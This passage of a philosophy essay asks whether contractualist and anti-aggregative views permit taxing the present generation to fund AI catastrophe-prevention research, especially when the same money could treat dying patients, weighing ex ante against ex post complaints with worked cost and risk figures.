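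Assessing each person's prospects by her own probabilities respects her judgement but gives a veto to anyone with an unusual enough belief. A town couldn't tax its residents for a flood wall if one of them was certain the river would never rise. Unanimous agreement can also be weaker evidence for a project than it looks. Half of a town might support a reservoir because they expect floods, and the other half because they expect drought. Every resident expects to benefit, but no single forecast supports both reasons.

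Frick means probabilities that reflect limited knowledge rather than randomness in nature, but this doesn't settle whose knowledge should count. The way contractualists describe complaints gives a better answer. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains that they consider standpoints, meaning the reasons that people in a certain position normally have for wanting something, rather than directly consulting the personal reasons of actual people. Anyone living beside a river has reason to want protection from floods, whatever she believes. The government can therefore justify the wall to the confident resident without persuading her.

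This works for the flood wall because the evidence about rivers is good, but knowing that someone is exposed to AI risk doesn't establish how likely she is to be harmed. The AI sceptics were mostly people with strong forecasting records who had heard the other side's arguments at length, so their view is hard to call unreasonable. If the government picks Ord's 10% and tells the sceptic that she benefits, it has decided the disputed question in its own favour.

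People also differ in how much they mind a risk, even when they agree about its size. Scharding (2020) objects that some members of the public could reasonably reject the risk limits that other contractualists propose, and recommends using the population's average attitude to risk. A government could apply this rule in practice, and could average people's beliefs in the same way. But a contractualist also has to justify the policy to people far from the average, who could fairly ask why other people's attitudes should determine what is good for them. The same objection applies to the representative person in Jones's model.

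### Whether the government may make her pay

Taxing people to fund safety research is easy to justify to those who gain from it. The research protects everyone whether or not they pay, so even a citizen who thinks it well worth $30 might let others pay. If many people did so, the research would be underfunded and all of them would be worse off. Each of them would be willing to pay if the others did too, and a tax ensures that they do. Exempting sceptics would be impractical, because anyone could claim to be one to avoid paying.

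The government needs another way to justify the tax to a sincere sceptic. It can't tell her that the tax is good for her given her own beliefs, as it could tell a child's parents about the vaccine in Mass Vaccination. Frick's Decomposition Test also seems to rule out the reply that she gains from other policies, since the test requires the government to be able to justify each action at the time.

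But a contractualist can compare the sceptic's complaint with the complaint someone else would have if the government did nothing. The programme costs the sceptic at most $30 if she is right, while doing nothing deprives every taxpayer of a net benefit worth $180 if Ord is right. Comparing one sceptic with one worried taxpayer therefore favours the programme.

A sceptic will say that the worried taxpayer's $180 rests on a mistake, and a government can't tax people to relieve every fear. It has to consider the evidence for each estimate. If it finds Ord's figure and the sceptics' figure equally credible, the research is worth about $105 to each American, including the sceptic, and leaves her $75 better off. The government can then honestly tell her that it took her view seriously and still judged the tax to be in her interest.

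She may reject that judgement, so the justification is weaker than the one Frick offers for the risky vaccine. It seems good enough for $30 over ten years. It would be much less convincing for the 15.8% of income in Jones's central case, about $13,000 a year for the average American, because a sceptic would have a serious complaint if the government turned out to be wrong.

### Compensation for people harmed anyway

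Safety research will not remove all the risk, so AI may still harm some of the people who paid for the research. Endörfer thinks that ex ante contractualism gives the wrong answer about what others owe people in this position. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who gets no benefit from air travel and loses an arm when debris falls from a plane. Ten million people live under flight paths as Jeb does, and each has a 1-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so about ten of them will be injured.

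Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. The government could promise that amount to anyone the debris hits, or it could give all ten million people 50 cents now and nothing later. For someone indifferent to risk, the two offers are equally good, and a dollar now would be better than the promise. Under ex ante contractualism, she then has no reason to insist on the promise. But it seems callous to tell Jeb, once he is injured, that his dollar settles the matter.

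One reply is that most people dislike risk and would prefer the promise. Endörfer answers that a larger payment in advance would change their minds, and Jeb would still get no help. Another reply is that we have a general duty to aid injured people. If that duty covers only emergency care, the treatment of Jeb is still callous. If it is generous enough to give him the equivalent of $500,000, an ex post contractualist could permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses one of its main advantages, that it prohibits fewer ordinary activities.

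Compensation matters little for a global catastrophe. Endörfer counts death as a harm that no payment can make up for, and after 5 billion deaths there might be no institution left to pay the survivors. A government can help only by reducing the risk beforehand. His objection applies in full to smaller AI accidents, because a citizen who has received $210 worth of extra safety still has a claim to compensation if an AI system later injures her.

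Jeb's case also raises the question of who should pay for the research. He can reject a principle that permits flying without compensation if flying with compensation would be better for him and cost others little. Similarly, a taxpayer can object to the $30 levy even if she agrees that the research is worth far more to her than $30, because a charge on the companies that create the risk could fund the same research and leave her with more money. If she uses AI, she would pay part of that charge through higher prices, while someone like Jeb would pay almost nothing. Her objection fails if the charge would burden some shareholder, employee or customer more than the levy burdens her.

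## When the same money could save people in greater danger

If taxpayers would otherwise have kept the money, nobody dies because it is spent on catastrophe prevention. But a government could spend the same money on patients who will die without treatment. A patient who dies for lack of treatment has about as strong a complaint as anyone can have, while a taxpayer who loses $30, or even $1,210, has a modest one at most. Critics of aggregation object to letting many small claims outweigh a claim as strong as the patient's, so this is where their objection to the present-generation case is strongest.

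### Ten patients or 100 million citizens

In Curran's example of this conflict, which she calls Catastrophic Risk, the philanthropist Arthur can fund either a medical procedure or research on AI security. The procedure will almost certainly save ten patients who have exhausted every other treatment and will otherwise die. The research concerns a country of 100 million people who face a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes, and Arthur's donation would halve that risk.

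The research would lower each citizen's risk by 1 in 2 million. Across 100 million people, that would save 50 lives on average, five times as many as the procedure would, so someone who adds up benefits across people would fund the research.

Ex ante, though, each patient has far more at stake than any citizen. The procedure would take her from certain death to almost certain survival, so her claim is about two million times as strong as a citizen's. On a view that forbids all adding up, Arthur must compare the claims in pairs, and so must pay for the procedure. The same is true under partial aggregation, unless a citizen's claim is strong enough to be relevant to a patient's.

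Curran argues that the separateness of persons and respect for the person with the most at stake count against adding up tiny improvements in people's prospects, just as they count against adding up trivial harms.

### The Sacrifice Test

She supports this with a test from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. People are morally allowed to care more about their own lives than about other people's. I don't have to die to save a stranger, even if her survival would do more good than mine, but I may not let her die to spare myself a sore throat. Voorhoeve thinks a similar limit applies when people compete for help. Because claiming help may deprive someone else of it, a person shouldn't press her claim if she would lose far less by going without help than the other person would.

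Under Curran's Sacrifice Test, a smaller harm is relevant to a larger one only if you may let another person suffer the larger harm to avoid suffering the smaller one yourself. When the larger harm is death, a sore throat fails the test, because you may not let someone die to avoid a sore throat. Losing both legs presumably passes, because you don't have to give up your legs to save a stranger's life.

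Curran then applies the test to a risk in a case called Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across the road. Nobody else can help, and the child will probably die if he does nothing. The road is fairly dangerous and he can't see far along it, so crossing carries a very small chance of being killed by a car. Curran expects most people to agree that Harry must cross. If so, a very small risk of death is irrelevant to a large one, and the citizens' claims in Catastrophic Risk count for no more against the patients' claims than headaches would.

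Someone suggested to Curran that people might react differently if Harry had to enter a lottery with a low risk of death to save the child. She isn't sure she shares that reaction, and thinks everyday cases deserve more weight, especially in a theory meant for practical use. That seems reasonable, but everyday cases tend to leave the size of the risk vague. Harry's risk could be one in a million or one in ten thousand, and the difference matters for spending on preventing catastrophes.

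### A claim 1,100 times as large

Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme would cut each American's risk of death over the decade by about 1 in 1,800, roughly 1,100 times the cut in Curran's example. About 41,000 people die on American roads each year, so the programme would reduce the average American's risk of death by as much as eliminating road deaths for more than four years. Francis cites a rate of about one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States. At that rate, Arthur's donation spares each citizen the risk of five car trips, and the programme spares each citizen the risk of about 5,600.

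Curran considers the objection that many catastrophes are much more likely than one in a million. She replies that claims are weak because we can reduce the risk only slightly, however large it is, and she attributes this to our limited control over the very far future. She is right that the strength of a claim depends on how much we can reduce the risk. But her explanation doesn't apply to a programme that a government starts now to prevent deaths within ten years, and anyone who accepts Shulman and Thornley's estimate has to consider a much stronger claim than the one she dismissed.

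It is less obvious that Harry must cross the road at a risk of 1 in 1,800. At $7 million per statistical life, avoiding that risk is worth about $3,850 to him, and few people would think he could let a child choke to save that much money. If converting the risk into money is a fair comparison, the claim still fails the Sacrifice Test. The $10 billion for AI safety research fails more clearly. If it removes 1% of the AI risk that Ord estimates, it cuts each American's risk by about 1 in 17,000, which is worth about $400.

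The comparison may not be entirely fair, because a father who won't risk leaving his children without a parent seems easier to excuse than one who won't give up the money, even if he would accept the same risk at work for $3,850 in extra pay.

A more serious difficulty is that the test considers one rescuer at a time. Suppose it costs $10 million to save a patient. The programme's $400 billion would then save 40,000 patients, or one for every 8,250 Americans. In the equivalent version of Risky Rescue, 8,250 people must all cross the road to save one child, each at a 1 in 1,800 risk of death. On average, four or five of them would die. Perhaps it would be wrong for any one of them to refuse if she were the only one who had to cross, but it is hard to believe that they would all do wrong by refusing. Curran could answer that this judgement relies on the number of people crossing, which critics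 of aggregation refuse to count. That is true, but refusing to count them seems less attractive here than it did when Harry was the only rescuer.

### Where the verdicts part

If treatment costs $10 million per patient, the government can either save 40,000 patients for certain or fund the programme and save 181,500 people in expectation. A cost-benefit analyst chooses the programme. A critic who judges ex ante and forbids all adding up across people chooses the patients, and so does a partial aggregationist who accepts Curran's view of relevance.

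Agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, but many treatments save a life for much less. Spending $400 billion to save 181,500 lives works out to about $2.2 million per life. If the government can save patients for less than that, it saves more lives by treating them, and the analyst and the critic agree that it should.

Such treatments may well exist. According to Shulman and Thornley, American researchers often use a threshold of $50,000 per quality-adjusted life-year for judging whether to fund a treatment, and Britain's health service uses £20,000 to £30,000. They consider both figures too low and poorly grounded. Still, at $50,000 per year of healthy life, a treatment that gives a patient forty such years costs $2 million, just under the break-even price. A health system that still has treatments like this to fund can therefore justify funding them first without appealing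 to contractualism.

If $10 billion of AI research removes 1% of Ord's risk, it saves about 19,000 Americans in expectation, at roughly $520,000 each. The government could instead use the money to treat 1,000 patients at $10 million each. Adding up small risks favors the research over any treatment that costs more than about $520,000 per life saved, so the two sides disagree about all such treatments.

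The price of treatment doesn't matter to someone who rejects all adding up of different people's claims. Even if the whole $400 billion could save only one patient, her claim would be 1,800 times as strong as any other citizen's, so the government would have to spend it all on her. Few people could accept this, which is a good reason to consider views that allow some adding up.

### Malaria nets and Fischer's concession

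In a 2023 essay for Rethink Priorities, Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author made the best-known contractualist argument about where donors should give. They compared work to reduce extinction risk with charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets.

Fischer and his co-author begin with the Transmitter Room and extend its reasoning to probabilities. Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the next hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. You can remove either Amy's risk or the risk to all 200. Helping the 200 prevents two deaths on average, while helping Amy prevents half a death, but they think Amy's claim probably takes priority because it is 50 times as strong as any of the others. They also argue that bed nets reduce some people's risk much more than work to prevent extinction reduces anyone's.

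This last step is weakest when the only beneficiaries are people alive now. Fischer and his co-author acknowledge that donating nets is rather like choosing people at random in some region, and that each person's risk may fall only a little. If a charity has to protect 2,000 people to prevent one death, each person's risk falls by 1 in 2,000, slightly less than an American's would under Shulman and Thornley's programme. Nets could still be a far better purchase, because they are cheap and the money would reach many more people. But that argument depends on how many people benefit, which a contractualist can consider only to break ties between similar claims.

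Fischer and his co-author also concede that if the probability of extinction from AI is high enough, and donors can reduce it by enough, then work on it "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism". They doubt that most people should think these conditions hold. The danger has to arrive soon enough to threaten people now alive, and estimates of the danger vary widely, and many are low. They add that people commonly assume such work might reduce the risk of extinction by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points.

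The present-generation case counts only dangers to people now alive, and on the shortest recent forecasts very capable AI is only a year or two away. If the AI research removed 1% of the risk that Ord estimates for the decade, it would reduce the risk by almost exactly one basis point (0.01 percentage points). Shulman and Thornley estimate that the whole programme would reduce it by ten. An ex ante contractualist who accepts those estimates therefore can't assume that nets are the better choice. She has to compare the cut in risk for each person who gets a net with the cut for each person whom the AI research protects.

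The concession helps much less against a patient who is certain to die. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, an American's total risk of dying in a global catastrophe this decade is about 1%. Even if a programme removed all of that risk, the patient's claim would be 100 times as strong as hers, and Amy probably won with a claim only 50 times as strong as her rivals'. If all the AI risk that Ord estimates fell within the next ten years and a programme could eliminate it, each citizen's claim would rise to about an eighteenth of the patient's. A partial aggregationist might allow claims of that strength to be added up, but nobody has proposed a research budget that could eliminate the risk.

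### Moreno on the near and medium term

Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation*, starts from a stricter view than Scanlon's. The philosopher John Taurek imagined a supply of medicine that could save either five people or one person, David, who needs all of it. Taurek saw no reason to save the five merely because there are more of them, since there is no one for whom five survivors are better than one. Moreno adopts Weyma Lübbe's version of this view, on which the fair solution is a lottery that gives all six people an equal chance. On this version, when claims differ in strength, we should look for the strongest individual claims, wherever they are.

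At first this favors helping people in the distant future, because so many people may live then that those who could gain most from our help, and those who will be worst off, probably haven't been born. But Moreno also discounts each claim by the chance that our help will work. We can be fairly sure that the right donation will save someone from malaria, but an attempt to help people thousands of years from now probably won't affect them at all.

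She concludes that non-aggregation favours helping people in the near to medium term. Many more people will live in the next few centuries than are alive today, so some will probably have very strong claims, and we may still be able to help them with reasonable confidence. Moreno reaches a similar result ex post, because extinction would affect everyone together. She thinks non-aggregationists can support work on extinction risk if it is tractable enough.

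An AI catastrophe within the next decade falls well inside this period. In 2022, Moreno could say that misaligned AI might well not affect anyone then alive, but that assumption is much less safe on current forecasts. On her view, the obstacle to funding AI research is therefore its low chance of success, whereas a patient's treatment is almost certain to work.

Because money is divisible, Moreno thinks a government can split it according to the strength of people's claims rather than give it all to those with the strongest. She gives no formula, but if the split were proportional to the strength of individual claims, at 1,800 to 1, catastrophe prevention would get about $220 million of the $400 billion. She also allows that a weak enough claim might get nothing, as when a broken arm competes with a threat to someone's life.

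Public institutions already follow something like her view in some cases. Moreno points out that American and European transplant networks don't simply save as many people as possible. Patients who need two organs keep a fair chance of getting them, even though the same organs could save two other people. So governments don't always treat lives as cost-benefit analysis would, and philosophers aren't the only people who resist it.

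### What people would agree to before they fall ill

Moreno also describes how non-aggregationists can accept a policy that saves the greater number. People who don't yet know which group they will be in can all agree to it, because it gives each of them the best chance of survival. Taurek's six people could have agreed to such a policy before they learned who would need all the medicine. The philosopher Michael Otsuka suggested to Francis that a government might use the same reasoning to justify reducing a small risk to many people.

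This approach favours the programme. If every American is equally likely to become one of the 40,000 patients, spending the $400 billion on treatment has a 1-in-8,250 chance of saving any given American's life, while spending it on the programme has a 1-in-1,800 chance. Each American should therefore prefer the programme, and we can reach that result without adding up people's claims.

But Moreno requires people's ignorance to be real, not just a device for making them impartial. A government that sets a treatment budget for the next ten years partly meets this condition, because many of the future patients are still healthy. The condition isn't met for people who are already ill, or who have an inherited disease that puts their chance of needing treatment far above 1 in 8,250. Some of the healthy people will also fall ill later and ask for treatment. Frick requires a government to be able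 to justify each action when it acts, so officials couldn't answer that these patients would once have agreed to go without.

Even so, the argument supports setting aside some money in advance for catastrophe prevention. It is weakest when officials have to take treatment away from people they can already name.

### One programme or 40,000 decisions

All these comparisons treat spending the $400 billion as a single decision, but governments often decide on much smaller amounts. Suppose an official allocates the money $10 million at a time, and each $10 million buys an equal share of the cut in risk. One share reduces each American's risk by 1 in 72 million. The same $10 million could save a patient, whose claim is as strong as before, so the official spends it on the patient. The same reasoning applies to every later share, and after 40,000 such decisions the programme has received no money.

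This is a problem for any threshold based on the size of the risk. A partial aggregationist who treats a cut in risk of at least 1 in 10,000 as relevant would approve the programme as a whole but reject every $10 million share of it. The AI research would pass as part of the package but fail as a separate budget line, because it cuts the risk by only 1 in 17,000. Road safety has the same problem, since no single crash barrier makes much difference to any one driver's risk.

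Judging the programme as a whole seems fairer to the citizens, because dividing it into shares weakens the citizens' claims but not the patients'. But a patient could reasonably reply that the government could save her and still carry out 39,999 of the 40,000 shares, without any citizen noticing the difference. The problem with this reply is that every other patient can make it too.

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran recognises that the problem of small risks also arises outside AI. She imagines a city of 10 million people below a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. The government can remove the danger with an expensive engineering project or pay to save Donald, a patient in a faraway city. Contractualism appears to favour Donald, yet governments seem obliged to deal with such dangers even when it means spending less on people at high risk.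 The project would cut each resident's risk by 1 in 2,000, a little less than Shulman and Thornley's programme would cut each American's.

Curran proposes judging whole programmes by the outcomes they can be expected to produce. If you hold one ticket in a 1,000-ticket lottery that would save 100,000 people, you can't expect to save anyone, but a ticket in each of 3,000 such lotteries gives you about a 95% chance of winning at least one. Similarly, a government that protects many towns from floods and earthquakes can be almost certain of saving somebody eventually, even if each project will probably save nobody. A contractualist can then compare the strong claims of the people the programme will save with the claims of patients like Donald. Curran thinks partial aggregationists could also accept a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives, which in the lottery example would take tickets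 in about 1,200 lotteries.

She doubts that this helps with catastrophic risks, because a programme would need an impractical number of projects. The obstacle is even greater on Shulman and Thornley's figures. They put the chance of a global catastrophe this decade at about 1.85%, so no set of measures can have a higher chance than that of preventing one in that time.

A government could get around this by bundling AI research with flood defences and road safety, since the bundle would certainly save lives. But Curran recognizes that useless projects could then be approved alongside useful ones. Suppose the other measures save 50,000 people, and the government adds $10 billion of AI research that achieves nothing but could have paid to treat 1,000 patients. The bundle saves far more people than it leaves untreated, so it still passes. Officials could prevent this by asking what each item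 adds, but then they would again be comparing single budget items with patients.

### Setting a threshold

Partial aggregationists seldom say how small a risk must be before it stops counting. Curran notes that philosophers have written little about tests for relevance, and Voorhoeve's account excludes claims that are "much smaller" without giving a ratio. Their judgments about particular cases give some idea of where a threshold might lie.

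Francis gives another case, in which you can either protect eight million New Yorkers from a 1-in-10,000 chance that a single event will kill them all, or save 100 Texans who will otherwise certainly die. Protecting New York saves 800 people in expectation, and Francis thinks you should do it.

| Choice | Cut in risk for each member of the larger group | How many times stronger the rival claim is | Verdict of the philosopher who devised the case |
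|---|---|---|---|
| AI research or ten patients | 1 in 2 million | 2 million | Save the patients |
| New Yorkers or Texans | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | Protect the New Yorkers |
| Volcano or Donald | 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 | A plausible theory should allow the volcano project |
| 200 people or Amy | 1 in 100 | 50 | Probably save Amy |

No single ratio fits all four verdicts. The volcano project is acceptable even though Donald's claim is 2,000 times as strong as any resident's, but Amy's claim probably takes priority though it is only 50 times as strong as her rivals'. Curran's two verdicts would fit a threshold somewhere between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 2 million. The $400 billion programme would then count as relevant, and the AI research on its own might or might not. But she doesn't propose such a threshold, and it would be hard to justify any particular point in that range.

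Francis avoids the problem by making a claim's relevance depend on how bad the harm would be, however unlikely it is. He imagines a lottery that will kill 800 randomly chosen New Yorkers out of eight million. You can save either the 800 or one Californian, Ted. Each New Yorker faces only a 1-in-10,000 risk, but it seems plainly wrong to let 800 people die to save Ted, so the New Yorkers' claims must be relevant to his. Francis then argues that the relevance of one person's claim can't depend on whether other people's claims can be satisfied along with it. If he is right, the New Yorkers' claims remain relevant when a single event threatens them all.

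Curran would object to extending the argument from the lottery to the single event, because preventing an unlikely catastrophe probably saves nobody. The argument is harder to reject in the lottery case itself, and even Frick, who judges complaints ex ante, appeals to other moral reasons in cases like it.

On Francis's view, less probable relevant claims weigh less, but they still count. A citizen's 1-in-1,800 claim has a small fraction of the weight of a patient's, and a 1-in-72-million claim has even less. Dividing the programme into $10 million shares therefore doesn't change whether the government should fund it. Each share saves between four and five people in expectation, while the same money would save one patient, so the government should fund every share.

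Francis doesn't think that a small risk of death gives someone a strong enough claim to make trivial claims irrelevant, so he has to accept that enough migraines could outweigh the death of one randomly chosen Californian. He defends this with the example of in-flight entertainment. Making the screens causes air pollution that has very probably killed at least one person, yet it is far from obvious that airlines should do without them. If he is right, a government that can save a patient only by spending more than $2.2 million should put the money into the programme instead, provided the programme does cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

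## Judging by outcomes when a catastrophe kills nearly everyone or no one

When catastrophe prevention competes with treating patients who will otherwise die, its defender might hope to make a stronger case by judging ex post, that is, by outcomes. Each person who dies for lack of prevention then has as strong a complaint as a patient, however small her risk was beforehand.

Judging by outcomes works when people face separate risks, as with the contaminated medicine. In one version of Curran's AI example, each of the 100 million citizens has an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. About 100 of them will die if the philanthropist Arthur pays for the ten patients' treatment, and about 50 if he pays for the research. Even someone who uses numbers only to break ties would favor the research, because the 50 extra complaints against death outweigh the patients' ten.

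If Shulman and Thornley's programme reduced separate risks in this way, it would save 181,500 Americans, give or take about a thousand. A government could then tell the patients that several times as many people would otherwise die.

### Why there are no fifty victims

In an AI catastrophe, people's risks are correlated. Curran points out that in her original example either all 100 million citizens die or none do, so no possible outcome contains 50 extra deaths. The figure of 50 is an average over a very few outcomes with 100 million deaths and all the others with none.

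Curran therefore considers each potential victim's complaint separately and discounts it according to how much the policy changes the probability of the harm. Arthur's donation lowers the probability of catastrophe by five in ten million, so each citizen's complaint is one two-millionth as strong as a complaint against certain death. If we can't add complaints together at all, the patients win. Curran thinks they also win under partial aggregation, because complaints this weak are irrelevant when compared with the patients' complaints. Arthur can't tell the patients that 50 other people would have died in their place, since he is almost certain that nobody would have.

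The same reasoning applies to the $400 billion programme. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate is that it has a 99.9% chance of averting no global catastrophe, and their best guess is 99.5%. If it does avert one, it saves about 180 million Americans.

Judging ex post makes the citizens' claims a little stronger. An American's ex ante claim is 1 in 1,800 partly because she might survive the catastrophe. Ex post, we can consider the complaint of whoever would die in it, discounted only to 1 in 1,000. For an event that spares nobody, the two standpoints give the same figure, so the dispute between them hardly matters here. Either way, a patient's claim is at least 1,000 times as strong as a citizen's.

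Curran's argument matters only when the money could be used to save patients. If taxpayers would otherwise keep the money, even a complaint discounted to a thousandth of its full weight is worth about $3,560 on the cautious assumptions, well above each person's $1,210 share of the cost.

### Whether to discount first

Curran discusses an objection that she credits to Kacper Kowalczyk. She discounts each complaint and then asks whether it is strong enough to be relevant. A partial aggregationist could reverse the order, deciding about relevance while the complaint is still one against death and discounting afterwards. The citizens' complaints are then relevant to the patients', and Arthur can add them up:

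100 million × 1/2,000,000 = 50 deaths, against 10.

He should fund the research. For the programme, the sum is 180 million × 1/1,000, or 180,000 deaths, compared with the 40,000 patients the government could save at $10 million each. So the order of the two steps can decide whether a partial aggregationist accepts the programme.

Curran replies with an example about air travel. A new flight path over a remote island would make many journeys much shorter, but it would expose the island's only inhabitant to a tiny risk that a plane will fall on him. Most people would allow it. But if we decide about relevance first, the passengers' convenience is irrelevant next to the islander's death. No amount of convenience could then justify the flight path, however small the risk, and a theory like that would forbid almost everything.

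The reply works if we compare every claim with every other before discounting, but we could instead compare claims only within each possible outcome. If a plane falls, the islander's death makes the passengers' convenience irrelevant. In every other outcome he loses nothing, so their convenience counts. After discounting, we weigh a tiny fraction of one death against almost the full convenience of thousands of passengers, and the flight path can go ahead. The same rule supports the programme. In the 1-in-1,000 outcome where it averts a catastrophe, the citizens' complaints against death are relevant to the patients', and the totals are again 180,000 and 40,000.

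Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, finds a different fault in this rule. Anne is trapped in a mine, and rescuing her would use up money that could cure a very large number of sore throats. Critics of aggregation think we should rescue her. But if there is a slight chance that she is already dead, the sore throats count in that outcome because nobody has a competing claim. Enough of them would then outweigh Anne's life, even after discounting for how unlikely that outcome is. Any real rescue might come too late, so the rule would give people like Anne almost no protection.

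Steuwer also considers requiring claims to be relevant across outcomes. If we apply this test before discounting, trying to save a miner who is almost certainly dead takes priority over relieving moderate chronic pain for any number of people. This result resembles the flight-path problem. Applying the test after discounting avoids it but brings back Curran's verdict on catastrophes.

Kowalczyk's objection has another possible defence. The flight path shows that a tiny risk of death shouldn't make convenience irrelevant, but not that such a risk is itself irrelevant when weighed against a certain death. Francis accepts the first claim and rejects the second, so he can allow both the flight path and the programme.

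His position has a cost, which Steuwer brings out with three choices:

- A vaccine would spare 40 million Californians a two-month limp but kill about ten of them at random. It seems permissible to use it.
- If we can prevent either ten random deaths in California or the loss of one known man's leg, many people would prevent the deaths.
- If we can prevent either the limps or the loss of the leg, a critic of aggregation would save the leg.

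These preferences form a cycle. Someone who keeps the first two may have to accept that enough limps outweigh the loss of a leg. A critic of aggregation who accepted this would concede a lot, but less than by refusing all protection against disasters that probably won't happen. The flight path example therefore defeats only the simplest version of Kowalczyk's objection.

### One expected death in four forms

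Four cases make it easier to judge whether correlation should matter at all. Michael Otsuka devised the first three, and Steuwer added the fourth. Each is a version of the choice between saving Bob Johnson's leg and protecting 40 million Californians from a danger.

| Case | Danger in California | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | Dust kills the one person with a certain genetic predisposition | 100% | 1 |
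| Wheel | A roulette wheel in the sky picks one person at random to die | 100% | 1 |
| Guns | Each person faces a gun with a separate 1-in-40-million chance of firing | 63% | 1 |
| Gas | A gas has a 1-in-40-million chance of turning toxic and killing everyone | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

Otsuka thinks the government should protect the Californians in Dust and Wheel, even though Bob then loses his leg. It would be odd to change the verdict in Guns merely because someone might not die. Steuwer illustrates this with a coin that decides which of two people suffers a harm. The harm isn't strictly guaranteed, since the coin could land on its edge, but that possibility makes no moral difference.

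An ex post view therefore needs a way to handle harms that may not happen. Steuwer suggests two principles that its supporters should want to accept. The first is to rank people in each outcome from worst off to best off, and discount the complaint of whoever occupies each place by the chance that the person in that place is harmed. In Guns, the worst-off Californian has a 63% chance of dying, the second worst-off 26% and the third 8%. The second principle, equal treatment for equal statistical loss, is to treat cases alike if they have the same expected losses and differ only in how those losses are distributed across possible outcomes. The reason is that a death is just as bad for the person who dies whether she dies alone or with millions of others.

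A defender of the programme needs the second principle, which treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of 180 million deaths like 180,000 certain ones. But the two principles conflict in Gas. Everyone in Gas shares the same fate, so even the worst-off Californian can complain only of a 1-in-40-million risk. To treat Gas like Wheel, we would have to add up 40 million tiny complaints, as a cost-benefit analyst adds up the viewers' complaints in the Transmitter Room.

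Steuwer concludes that ex post contractualists should permit the gas and give up equal treatment. They, too, would then neglect statistical victims in some cases, which they usually criticize ex ante views for doing. His own view is a form of ex ante contractualism, so he can accept this conclusion more easily than they can.

Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, defends an ex post rule that gives up equal treatment and tells us to minimise the expected strength of the strongest complaint. Suppose Ann and Bob each face a 50% risk of death. If exactly one of them will die, someone is certain to have a complaint against death. If their risks are independent, there is only a 75% chance that anyone dies. Rüger therefore prefers independent risks, although the expected number of deaths is one either way.

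By the same reasoning, it would be better still for a single coin toss to decide whether both live or both die, because the chance of any death is then only 50%. The rule also implies that a government should accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 180 million people to avoid the certain death of one. Curran's discounting has the same implication if we combine it with full anti-aggregation. This implication is very hard to believe, and gives us a stronger reason to doubt the ex post case against the programme than anything about flight paths. Curran allows that readers may take her argument as evidence against anti-aggregative views.

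When risks are independent, ex post verdicts also depend on population size. Steuwer imagines a water treatment that would save every Californian from losing a little finger but give each a separate 1-in-40-million risk of death. Someone in the state will probably die, so an ex post contractualist forbids the treatment. In Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, the chance of a death is only about 1%, so the treatment may be permissible there. If every county is small enough, the treatment could be permissible in each one even though it is forbidden statewide. A catastrophe that kills everyone doesn't create this problem, because its probability is the same for a county as for the whole world. But this also means the case for preventing it gets no stronger as more people are threatened.

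### A revolver and a box

Zameska also argues against equal treatment using a choice between firing a revolver at a man and destroying a box that may contain someone. Each option has a one-in-six chance of killing a person, so equal treatment makes them equivalent, but Zameska thinks contractualists must destroy the box.

On this argument, if the box contains a person, destroying it and firing the revolver both threaten someone with death, and you could justify either. If the box is empty, destroying it wrongs nobody, but firing endangers a man for the sake of someone who doesn't exist. Contractualism is about what actual people can justify to one another, so you would have no justification to offer him. Only destroying the box is therefore justifiable in every case. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because you might still end up firing.

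Zameska puts this in terms of the standpoints that contractualists consider. The man facing the revolver occupies a definite standpoint because we know that somebody is there, while the standpoint of the person in the box is indefinite because the box may be empty. When the harms are equal, definite standpoints take priority over indefinite ones.

One difficulty is that the argument treats two kinds of ignorance differently. Suppose the box contains someone and the revolver would have fired an empty chamber. Destroying the box then kills a person to spare a man who would not have been hurt. Zameska still counts the man's complaint in full, because the version of ex post contractualism under discussion does not discount harms by their probability. But if an act can be justifiable despite ignorance about the bullet, it isn't obvious why ignorance about the box should make it unjustifiable.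 Zameska's answer is that the man at least exists, so you owe someone a justification.

The view also seems to require destroying a box with a one-in-six chance of containing 100 people. Zameska accepts that this sounds extremely implausible but attributes it to contractualism's general ban on aggregation.

### Whether citizens are in front of the revolver or in the box

Zameska's distinction can apply to AI in two ways. The first takes the standpoint of a person exposed to an AI catastrophe, as every living American is. Such a person is like the man facing the revolver, except that the programme removes a danger of 1 in 1,800 rather than 1 in 6. Her standpoint is as definite as a patient's and, without discounting, her complaint against death is as strong, so a tie-breaker based on numbers would favour the programme.

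That result is too favourable to be credible. The islander under the flight path also exists, so he has a full complaint against any risk of a falling plane. An undiscounted view that protects citizens from catastrophe must therefore also protect everyone from almost every other risk.

The other possible standpoint is that of a person who dies in an AI catastrophe because the government didn't fund the programme. There is a 99.9% chance that nobody will occupy it. The patients would then have priority. Zameska also tentatively suggests multiplying the strength of a complaint by the chance that someone occupies its standpoint. This would reduce the victim's complaint to a thousandth of its strength, the same as under Curran's rule.

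The first description fits the argument better. We could also describe the man's standpoint as that of a person whom the bullet kills, but it would then have a five-in-six chance of being empty, just like the box, and the contrast between the two options would disappear. Zameska needs to describe people by the danger they are in, not by whether it harms them.

Described that way, the argument doesn't count against protecting people who are already alive. It gives no reason to treat Gas differently from Wheel, because all the Californians exist in both. The argument is a bigger problem for longtermists, since the people they hope to protect may never exist. A critic can therefore accept that Zameska has refuted equal treatment as a universal principle and still hold that equal treatment applies to every death counted in the present-generation case.

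### Combining the outcome and the risk

Suikkanen argues that people can object both to the harm they suffer and to the risk imposed on them. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still object to the risk. If it does fire, Smith can object to the risk as well as his death. Since both objections are his, a contractualist can add them together. Suikkanen uses this to defend the risky vaccine in Frick's Mass Vaccination. A child who dies from it has one very strong objection, but with the safe vaccine every child can object both to having a paralysed leg and to having been certain to get one.

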